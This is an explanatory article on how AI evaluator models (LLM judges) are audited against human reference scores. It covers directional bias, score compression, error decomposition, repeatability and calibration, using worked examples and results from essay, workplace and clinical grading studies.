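# Directional bias and miscalibrated spread in the judgments of AI evaluators

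## How AI outputs are graded and how the graders are audited

An AI evaluator is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Most researchers call it a judge or an autograder. Developers use judges to compare models, to decide which ones to release and, in training, to reward good answers. Judges mostly grade work that a simple program can't check. A program can confirm that code runs or that a sum is correct, but someone has to read a legal summary or medical advice to score how usable or sound it is, and increasingly a model does this. Judges make mistakes, as do the people they replace. An audit compares a judge's scores with scores from trusted people to find out what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

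### What a judge does

An AI judge gets its task as a written prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It then provides the question, the response and a format for the reply, with step-by-step reasoning first and a whole number last. A few lines of code extract the number from the model's reply.

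That number is generated text like any other. The meaning of a 7 depends on the wording of the prompt and on tendencies the model picked up in training, so two judges can rank answers the same way and still give quite different numbers. Developers try to reduce this variation with rubrics, which describe the work that deserves each score. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, audited 33 judge set-ups on a nine-point scale for AI responses to workplace tasks. A 1 means that the response needs complete rework, a 7 that it is just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 that it is superior without edits.

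Other judges give only a verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), models saw trivia answers alongside the accepted answers and could reply only "correct" or "incorrect". A judge can also state the probability that a response is correct, such as 80%, or give a verdict along with its confidence in that verdict, as judges did in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). Either number is the judge's stated uncertainty, a claim about its own reliability that needs checking separately from its verdicts.

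AI judges are used mainly because they save time and money. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, had experienced professionals compare AI work products with human ones. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the published results rest on nine comparisons per task for each model, over 220 tasks. At that pace, grading a single model takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, about a working year. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found that a judge with one good rubric sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, the human grading in that comparison was a small pilot, and nonexperts are a weak standard to compare against.

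Rigid code checks cost even less, but they can reject correct answers over trivial differences. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grading code rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed the grading and several other faults, the score rose to 95%.

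Judges also apply the same rules to every model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this advantage in a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. But consistency does not guarantee agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

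### Four uses of a score

Suppose a judge scores every output two points too low. How much harm this does depends on what people do with the scores.

1. Ranking systems against each other: the order stays the same, since every system loses the same two points.
2. Reporting an average: the average comes out two points too low.
3. Applying a threshold, such as "7 or higher passes": every output that deserved a 7 or an 8 now fails.
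4. Deciding which outputs a person should check: a rule like "check everything below 4" now sends the reviewer too many outputs, while "check the lowest-scoring twentieth" picks the same ones as before.

In practice, judges that often score individual answers wrongly can still rank models accurately. Thakur and colleagues compared judges with human graders on the answers of nine models. Two of the judges, the small model Mistral 7B and a program that only searched each response for the accepted answer, agreed much less well with people on single answers than the best judges did. Yet they ranked the nine models in almost exactly the human order, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). Thakur and colleagues compare a consistently low-scoring judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the class correctly.

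An average score can change with the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and got a score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published using a different judge. The score was 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard version and 6.4 points lower on a third version, so no single constant could have corrected all three.

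This matters most for claims about level. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a judge to grade answers to business-school cases and reported averages of 88.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If that judge were five points too generous throughout, the order and the gaps would stand, but the evidence for the paper's headline, that AI performance on such work is already high, would be weaker than it looks. (The team did have human annotators grade a subset blind, as a check.)

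When responses must meet a pass mark, the same shift can overturn the conclusion. Lyu and Thompson imagine a worker with paralegal experience who scores five AI-drafted case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 7, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none, although they agree perfectly on the order. In the real test sample, workers accepted 61.1% of the AI responses, while the judges' acceptance rates on those responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A uniform shift does not fully explain that range, since the judge with the highest rate gave nearly every response the same score.

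*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) proposes that a school have a model score all its essays and send the predicted extremes to human reviewers. If the model scored too high, reviewers would get merely good essays among the predicted best and miss some of the weakest, so the proposal includes a correction, which the school fits on a few dozen essays per prompt that teachers have also scored. Radharapu and colleagues instead describe sending human reviewers the verdicts the judge is unsure of. Shifted scores need not do harm under that rule, but overconfidence does, because it keeps wrong verdicts from reaching a reviewer.

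### The audit set and the reference score

An audit set is a sample of outputs that both the judge and trusted graders have scored. The trusted graders supply the reference score, which the judge is supposed to reproduce. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, explains the procedure through an invented researcher named Florence. She grades 100 model answers by hand on a scale from 1 to 10, finds it very slow, and gives a judge her rubric and a few graded examples. Before trusting the judge, she runs it on the same 100 answers. In the simulated data, the judge scores lower than she does, so she can rewrite its prompt or allow for the difference.

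The same design works for pass or fail verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls the sample scored by both humans and the judge a calibration dataset, and uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. These mistakes distort the raw pass rate unless they happen to cancel out.

The audit sample has to resemble the outputs the judge will score, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a representative sample for this reason. An audit full of obviously good answers would reveal very little about how the judge scores bad ones.

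Reference scores also contain errors, because graders disagree. In Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark, human experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an experimental automated grader agreed with them on 66%. The automated grader was therefore only five points short of a second expert, though far from perfect agreement. In *MeditronFO*, the judge even matched physicians' verdicts slightly better than the physicians matched one another, at 0.698 against 0.672 on a measure that reaches 1 for perfect agreement. Trivia is much easier to grade. Thakur and colleagues found that their human graders matched the group's majority vote 98.5% of the time, and the team then used only one grader per answer.

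Some disagreement is about what counts as good work. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, where 0 means no linear relation. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness does not seem to explain the gap, and the three experts together predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. The two groups seem to have applied different standards. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and whoever runs the audit has to decide whose standard the judge should meet.

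Random errors in the reference ratings do less harm than a consistent bias. With enough outputs, errors in both directions cancel out, so the mean difference between judge and reference stays about right, although the correlation comes out too low. Lyu and Thompson have only one human rating per response, so they cannot tell whether the worker or the judge is at fault in a particular disagreement, but averages over their data can still be about right if the workers' errors are random. A consistent bias stays in the average. If the reference graders are harsh, a fair judge will look generous, and nothing in the audit set will reveal the graders' bias.

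### Five scored outputs

Four basic statistics are enough to interpret much of an audit set. The following invented audit set has five outputs graded on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Output | Reference score | Judge's score | Judge minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| D | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| E | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. It is 6 for the reference and 7 for the judge.

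The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. To get it, take each score's distance from the mean, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. The reference scores lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points from their mean, the squares average 8, and the standard deviation is about 2.8. For the judge the squares average 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, half as much. (Statistical software often divides by four here instead of five, which raises both figures and leaves their ratio alone.)

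Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we multiply each output's two distances from the means, keeping their plus and minus signs, and average the products, which gives 3.2. Dividing that by both standard deviations gives 0.8, quite a high correlation. It would still be 0.8 if we added three points to every one of the judge's scores or doubled them all, so a correlation cannot show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low.

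The regression slope is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line through the scores. With the reference score on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis, the slope is 3.2 divided by 8, or 0.4, so the judge's score rises by 0.4 on average when the reference score rises by one point. The slope depends on which score is used to predict the other. The line that predicts the reference score from the judge's score has a slope of 3.2 divided by 2, or 1.6, whereas inverting the first slope (1 divided by 0.4) gives 2.5. These two values would be equal only if the scores were perfectly correlated.

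### Three questions for an audit

An evaluator's directional bias is the average difference between its scores and the reference scores. In the table, this bias is +1.

This judge may not be using the scale correctly. It gives the worst output a 6 and the best an 8, while the reference graders gave them a 2 and a 10. Compression is the error in which a real difference in quality produces too small a difference in score, and a slope of 0.4 is a reason to suspect it.

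An audit can also check whether the judge's stated uncertainty matches its actual error. Suppose the judge had claimed, for every score, to be 90% sure of being within one point of the reference. It was that close on only three of the five outputs (B, C and D). This would suggest overconfidence, meaning that the judge stated less uncertainty than its actual error warrants, although five outputs are far too few to establish it.

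Fixing one of these errors does not necessarily fix the others. Subtracting one point from each of the judge's scores removes the directional bias, but output A's score is still three points too high, E's is now three points too low, and the judge is still within one point only three times out of five.

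## Shifted scores and compressed scores

A straight-line model of how a judge turns quality into a score makes directional bias and compression easy to tell apart:

j = a + b·q + e

Here q is the quality of an output and j is the score the judge gives it. The slope b is the number of points the score rises, on average, when quality rises by one point. The intercept a is the predicted score for an output of zero quality. The term e is judge noise, which varies from output to output, averages zero and is uncorrelated with quality.

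A perfect judge has an intercept of 0, a slope of 1 and no noise. A judge with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −5 shifts every score down by five points. A judge with a slope below 1 compresses scores, and at a slope of 0 it gives good and bad work the same average score. These examples assume that quality, q, is known exactly, because that makes the logic clearer. A real audit has to use a reference score in place of q, and that score contains errors.

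Suppose a judge scores outputs on a 100-point scale. The outputs' quality, q, has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The judge gives each output a score of j = 25 + 0.5q + e, where e is noise with a standard deviation of 5.

| Quality | Judge's average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | +5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 70 | 60 | −10 |
| 80 | 65 | −15 |

### Why the intercept is not the bias

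The judge's mean score is 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, and mean quality is 60, so the directional bias is −5. The intercept is +25. Anyone who took the intercept for the bias would think this judge very generous, when on average it is five points too harsh. The general formula is

bias = a + (b − 1) × mean quality

and the two numbers are always equal only when the slope is exactly 1. Otherwise the intercept describes outputs of zero quality, which in this example lie six standard deviations below the mean and probably don't exist.

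The formula also shows that a compressed judge's bias depends on what it is grading. This judge has no bias on a set of outputs with a mean quality of 50. If developers audited it on such a set and then used it on a better model, whose outputs averaged 70, the same judge would score them 10 points too low. The measured gap between the two models would be 10 points instead of 20, whereas a pure shift would not change that gap.

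### What a low slope can mean

The slope has a simple relation to two statistics that audits often report, the correlation and the standard deviations. To derive it, take an output's distance from mean quality. According to the model, the judge's score lies b times that distance from the judge's own mean, plus noise. Multiply the two distances and average over all outputs. The noise drops out, because it has no correlation with quality, and what remains is b times the variance of quality (the square of its standard deviation). Dividing by both standard deviations turns this average product into the correlation r, so r equals b times the standard deviation of quality divided by that of the judge's scores. Rearranged:

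b = r × (SD of judge's scores ÷ SD of quality)

In the example, quality contributes 0.5² × 100, or 25, to the variance of the judge's scores, and noise contributes another 25. The total variance is 50, so the standard deviation is 7.07. The correlation is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 7.07, or 0.71. The ratio of standard deviations also happens to be 0.71, and multiplying the two gives the slope of 0.5.

Very different judges can share that slope. Suppose one judge gets the relative distances between outputs exactly right but uses only half the correct spread. Its correlation is 1 and its ratio is 0.5. Suppose another gives the correct score half the time and otherwise copies the score of another output at random. It uses the whole scale, so its ratio is 1, but its correlation is 0.5. On average, its scores also respond to quality half as strongly as they should, but because it guesses, not because it avoids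 high and low scores. Stretching the scores would completely fix the first judge but would mostly magnify the second judge's guesses.

Noise doesn't always lower the slope. If the running example's judge had twice as much noise, with a standard deviation of 10, the slope would still be 0.5. The correlation would fall to 0.45, and the standard deviation of the scores would rise to 11.2, higher than that of quality. An auditor who compared only the standard deviations would conclude that this judge exaggerates differences, even though it halves them.

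Real judges are hard to sort into these types. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score the Clock Drawing Test, in which people draw a clock face and a clinician grades it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Their benchmark had 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. OpenAI's GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of them, but it often missed the extreme scores that screening for cognitive impairment depends on. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5.

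Any imperfect grader would show some of this compression, because an error on a 0 can only go up and an error on a 5 can only go down. An image model that the team had trained on scored drawings also erred toward the middle, on 25.6% of the drawings against GPT-5's 34.0%, and its slope was only 0.049 higher. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores although it can recognise work that deserves them, noting that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved only a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one. Those numbers fit a judge that can't tell a 4 from a 5 at least as well as they fit one that avoids extreme scores. Putting 30 scored examples in the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, so some of its errors on them may have come from not knowing what clinicians require for a 5. The examples raised its accuracy on the 0s only from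 35% to 41%.

### Splitting the error into parts

To measure how far off a judge is overall, auditors often square the difference between each score and the true value and average the squares. This mean squared error splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × (SD of j) × (SD of q) × (1 − r)

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training prediction models, proves the formula, which holds for any two sets of scores. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus 2r times the product of their standard deviations, and regrouping those terms gives the formula. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi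 and Salam, 2000) had already recommended the general approach over correlation and regression for checking simulations against measurements.

For the running example, the calculation goes as follows.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias | (55 − 60)² | 25 | 33% |
| Unequal spread | (7.07 − 10)² | 8.6 | 11% |
| Imperfect correlation | 2 × 7.07 × 10 × (1 − 0.71) | 41.4 | 55% |
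| Total | | 75 | |

(The last calculation uses the unrounded correlation, 0.7071, and the shares don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The 8.6 understates the error due to compression, because noise widens the spread of the judge's scores and so hides part of the compression when standard deviations are compared. The straight-line model splits the same 75 points differently, with 25 from bias, 25 from the slope being 0.5 instead of 1, and 25 from noise. Both splits are correct. The one in the table can be calculated from commonly published statistics, but compression contributes to two of its rows.

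### Why correlation and rank agreement miss a shift

Researchers often choose judges by their correlation with human graders, or by how often they put two answers in the same order as people do. As the example of five scored outputs showed, shifting or stretching all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, because it depends only on how many standard deviations each score is from the mean. Ranks are even less sensitive, since they change only when the order of the scores changes.

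Lyu and Thompson show that task averages can also change without affecting the order of the answers within each task. Stretching and shifting the scores within a task can give it any average while preserving that order. A nine-point scale limits these changes, but they still occur. In their data, they found more than 7,000 cases in which a judge and the workers ordered the responses the same way within each of two tasks, yet their averages moved in opposite directions from one task to the other, by at least 0.6 points.

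Medical researchers have had the same problem when comparing human raters. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other. The rank correlation is still 0.94. The disagreement is hard to see when one rater's scores are plotted against the other's, but obvious in a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between the two scores against their average.

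### Workplace tasks: 33 judges and one set of workers

Lyu and Thompson's audit shows how large these errors get in practice. The audit, called O\*NET-Bench, is built from an existing survey in which people rated AI responses to tasks from their own line of work. (O\*NET is a US database of occupations.) The survey has 45,796 ratings. The test sample contains 4,501 of them, one per response, and its tasks and workers are not in the training data. The 33 judges are configurations of models from six families, so the same model can appear several times with different prompts, examples or training.

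All 33 judges had a directional bias. Every 95% confidence interval excluded zero, though only narrowly for GPT-OSS-120B (0.01 to 0.22). Twenty-nine judges scored lower than the workers and four scored higher, with a median bias of −1.18 points on the nine-point scale. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest and gave a lower score than the worker on 86% of the responses.

The table below shows a few of the judges. Acceptance again means a score of 7 or higher. Pair accuracy is the share of response pairs that the judge ordered the same way as the workers did, with half credit for ties, so a coin flip would get 0.5.

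| Judge | Bias | Pair accuracy | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 0.595 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, several responses at once | −1.49 | 0.632 | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, several responses at once | −0.65 | 0.658 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | +0.12 | 0.545 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 0.507 | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | +1.21 | 0.596 | 89.8% |
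| Same score for every response | −0.05 | 0.500 | 0% |
| Workers | 0 | | 61.1% |

Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen that was given one response at a time were equally good at ordering responses, yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Across the judges that scored nearly the whole sample, pair accuracy was only weakly related to bias, and it wasn't very high for any of them. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each response reached a pair accuracy of 0.643, close to the best judge's 0.658, but it was trained on 36,649 ratings.

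Bias depends on the whole configuration, not just the model. GPT-OSS went from slightly generous to 1.49 points too harsh when the prompt showed it several responses together, along with a few scored examples. For a fixed configuration, though, the bias was quite stable. GPT-5.4-mini's scores were 2.50 points too low on the test sample and 2.49 points too low on a separate set of tasks and workers. Random errors in the workers' ratings can't explain gaps like these, but general leniency among the workers could.

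A judge with little bias can still accept many more or fewer responses than the workers do. When scoring one response at a time, GPT-OSS had the smallest average error of all 33 judges, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Its scores were compressed, with a standard deviation 0.83 times that of the workers' ratings, and their mean was just above the pass mark of 7. Compression pulls scores toward the judge's mean, so it raised many failing responses above the pass mark. The last judge in the table is a control with completely compressed scores. It gives every response 6.92, the average rating from the training data. It has almost no bias, but it rejects everything because 6.92 is just below the pass mark.

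The compression of GPT-OSS is stronger than it looks from the ratio of 0.83, because its rank correlation with the workers' ratings was only 0.09. Multiplying the two, as in the slope formula, gives a slope of roughly 0.08. When a worker rated one response five points higher than another, GPT-OSS rated it less than half a point higher on average. The slope for true quality is probably higher, because random errors in the workers' ratings also lower the slope. Even so, most of the spread in GPT-OSS's scores seems to have had little to do with what the workers valued.

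Choosing a judge by its bias alone can therefore backfire. Lyu and Thompson split the test tasks in half at random 1,000 times, picked the best judge on one half and checked its acceptance rate on the other. Picking the judge with the smallest bias selected GPT-OSS every time, and its acceptance rate differed from the workers' by 17.3 percentage points on average. Picking by pair accuracy reduced the error to 10.5 points, and picking the judge whose acceptance rate was closest to the workers' reduced it to 5.8 points with little loss of pair accuracy. They had already seen all the judges' results on these tasks, so this compares the selection rules only on this group of judges and doesn't predict how well each rule would do elsewhere.

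One possible cause of odd score distributions is that language models favour certain numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested for this by asking five smaller models to pick random numbers from the scoring range. When each model then acted as a judge, they reduced the probability of the numbers it had picked most often. For one Llama model that scored summaries, this cut the mean squared error from 4.86 to 1.12, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.09 to 0.14. The adjustment therefore mostly corrected the level and spread of the scores, and the judge was still poor at telling good summaries from bad ones. It made almost no difference to that model's error on another task, scoring the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

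Judges can also be too generous. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored 302 responses more generously than human experts did. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had a bias of only about −1 percentage point because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its scores differed from the experts' by 10 points on average.

### Essays: the same work scored by twelve judges

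Comparing judges is easiest when they all grade exactly the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 judges from four providers. The main material was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, for a total of 1,000. Another 1,400 essays were in English and came from a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times. (One judge became unavailable before the English part, which left 11.)

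Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The preregistration was kept in the author's own files, so outsiders have to trust its date, but the paper reports two failed predictions as prominently as the successful ones.

The judges differed widely in severity, the term educational testing uses for a rater's tendency to score low. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points. That is about 44 points per criterion, slightly more than one 40-point step on the scoring scale. The correlations with the human scores did not reflect this difference, as all 12 were between 0.47 and 0.56, with Llama at 0.50 and Sonnet at 0.53.

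The judges' harshness in absolute terms is less certain, because the Portuguese reference scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows who the graders were or how consistently they worked. If the graders were generous, all the judges will look too harsh. The 219-point spread compares the judges with one another, so it doesn't depend on the reference scores.

The English essays have a better reference, two trained raters whose average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge was 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people isn't quite fair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

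A judge's severity in one setting did not reliably predict its severity in another. All 11 judges scored below the trained raters on every set of English essays, including Llama 3.3, the only generous judge in Portuguese. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge in Portuguese, but in English it and Llama were almost equally harsh, scoring 18% and 19% of the scale below the raters. Rewording the scoring instructions hardly changed the order of the judges in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

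The error formula shows that Llama and Sonnet went wrong in different ways on the Portuguese essays. Sonnet's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was 243 points, the worst of the 12, and its bias of −189 accounts for about 60% of its squared error. Llama's typical error was 183 points, and bias accounts for only about 3% of its squared error. Without their biases, Sonnet's typical error would be about 153 points, the lowest in the group, and Llama's would be about 180, the highest. Both would still be large relative to the human scores' standard deviation of about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human score would do as well as the bias-free Llama.

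The scores also showed signs of compression. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme noisy scores to be followed by less extreme ones, exaggerates that pattern, so Sunkavalli treats both figures as upper limits.

### Where the differences between scores come from

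Sunkavalli used 12 judges, 977 essays and three rounds of scoring to work out how much each source of variation contributed to the Portuguese scores.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (among essays on the same topic) | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |
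| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular topic | 245 | 1.0% |

The judges agreed fairly well about which essays were better, since differences among the essays accounted for more than half of the variance. Differences in the judges' overall severity were the next largest source. Their variance of 4,048 corresponds to a standard deviation of 64 points, so the choice of judge alone could easily raise or lower an essay's score by that much.

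In terms of the straight-line model, the severity row reflects how much directional bias varies from judge to judge. The row for reactions to particular essays combines differences in the judges' slopes with each judge's stable likes and dislikes that quality doesn't explain. Only the 7.8% from repeated scoring is noise in the everyday sense, where the same judge gives the same essay a different score on another run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the differences in severity or in reactions to particular essays.

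The table can't show errors that all the judges share. The average bias of the 12 judges was −88 points, and none of it appears in the severity row, which measures only how far the judges differ from one another. The table can't show shared compression either. If every judge had a slope of 0.5, they would agree with one another just as well, and the essay row would be smaller than it should be. Finding shared errors requires a reference from outside the group. The percentages also depend on the essays, which Sunkavalli chose to cover a range of human scores.

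### Does severity change which judge looks best?

Sunkavalli also predicted that differences this large would distort comparisons between judges, so correcting for severity would change which judges seemed to agree best with people. The test measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, a standard statistic in essay scoring that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Unlike a correlation, kappa usually falls when a judge's scores are shifted, so a harsh judge could rank below a lenient one that is no better at telling essays apart.

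For the test, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on each criterion from a random half of the essays. Sunkavalli then subtracted those estimates from the judge's scores on the other half, rounded the results to permitted scores, and ranked the judges on that half with and without the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. To see what chance could produce, Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges many times and recorded the largest reversal each time. A real effect would have had to exceed 0.107, so the prediction failed.

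This is fairly weak evidence that severity is harmless when choosing a judge. The kappas of the 12 judges on the full set of essays ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so this test could detect a reversal only if it was more than half as large as the gap between the best and worst judges. Smaller reversals may well be real, and Sunkavalli says the result limits their size but does not rule them out. The order of neighbouring judges in the ranking was also mostly due to chance before any correction, so it is hard to say whether a correction has put two judges in the wrong order or the right one.

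## Misstated uncertainty

A judge's "spread" can mean how much its scores vary from one output to another, which the previous section compared with the variation in quality. It can also mean how much the score of a single output varies when the judge grades it again, or the uncertainty the judge states, as in "72, plus or minus 3". A judge can get any one of these right and the other two wrong.

Suppose three judges grade a set of outputs without reading them. The outputs' quality has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10.

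| Judge | SD across outputs | SD on repeats | Typical error | Stated SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks random numbers with mean 60 and SD 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 3 |
| Always answers 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Picks random numbers with mean 60 and SD 5 | 5 | 5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The first judge's scores vary across outputs exactly as much as quality does, but they change on every repeat, and its stated confidence is far too high. The second judge gives the same score on every repeat, but both its spread across outputs and its stated confidence are wrong. The third judge states its error accurately, but its scores vary too little across outputs and too much on repeats.

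### Repeating a judgment

Repeatability is the easiest of the three to measure, because it needs no reference scores, but it can be mistaken for accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models grade 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. Llama 3 8B gave the same score each time on 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores were 27.7 points away from the average of nine human graders, mostly because it was 23 points too generous, and their correlation with the human scores was only 0.275. The humans agreed with one another almost perfectly, so they were not the source of the error.

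Larger models can also give repeatable but biased verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges that pick the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts. But when the judges saw every pair in both orders, Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts and Gemini in about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. High repeatability doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Not every judge was this biased, as Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of 50%.

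Repeatability also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero made one judge fully repeatable, but the harsh judges stayed about as harsh, because no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

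The variation between repeats also does not include all of the judge noise, because a judge's stable reactions to particular outputs affect every repeat in the same way. An auditor who used that variation to measure the judge's error would miss these reactions, along with the directional bias and the compression.

### Calibration and coverage

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). The usual summary measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we group the verdicts by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

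Suppose a judge is 90% confident in 60 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 60% confident in 40 verdicts, of which 24 are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first group and matches it in the second. The first group contains 60% of the verdicts, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

A low calibration error does not make a judge's confidence useful. The judge was right on 69 of the 100 verdicts, so it would have had a calibration error of zero if it had stated 69% every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that constant confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), also depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from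 wrong ones. Lower is better, and the score is 0.214 for the constant 69% and 0.209 for a judge that states 75% for the first group and 60% for the second.

For numerical scores, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A judge's 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time.

The judge from the previous section scores j = 25 + 0.5q + e, with a noise SD of 5. If it states an SD of 3 for every score and errors are normally distributed, its 95% intervals extend 1.96 × 3 = 5.9 points to each side of the score. Its actual errors have a mean of −5 and an SD of 7.07, so only 49% of them fall within 5.9 points of zero.

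| Repair | Intervals containing the true quality |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Remove the shift of 5 points | 59% |
| Widen the intervals to match an SD of 7.07 | 89% |
| Both | 95% |

Intervals that are too narrow account for 36 to 40 percentage points of the 46-point shortfall, and the shift accounts for the other 6 to 11, depending on which problem is corrected first.

Even if this judge stated the correct noise SD of 5, its intervals would contain the true quality only 73% of the time, because they would not account for the shift or the compression. The original intervals' 49% coverage is also an average over outputs that differ widely in quality. Their coverage is 76% at a quality of 50, where the judge has no average error, but only about 3% at a quality of 80.

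### How overconfident are judges?

The results depend heavily on the task. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The models gave a verdict and a confidence level for each pair. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model at 77.4%, had an error of 12 points.

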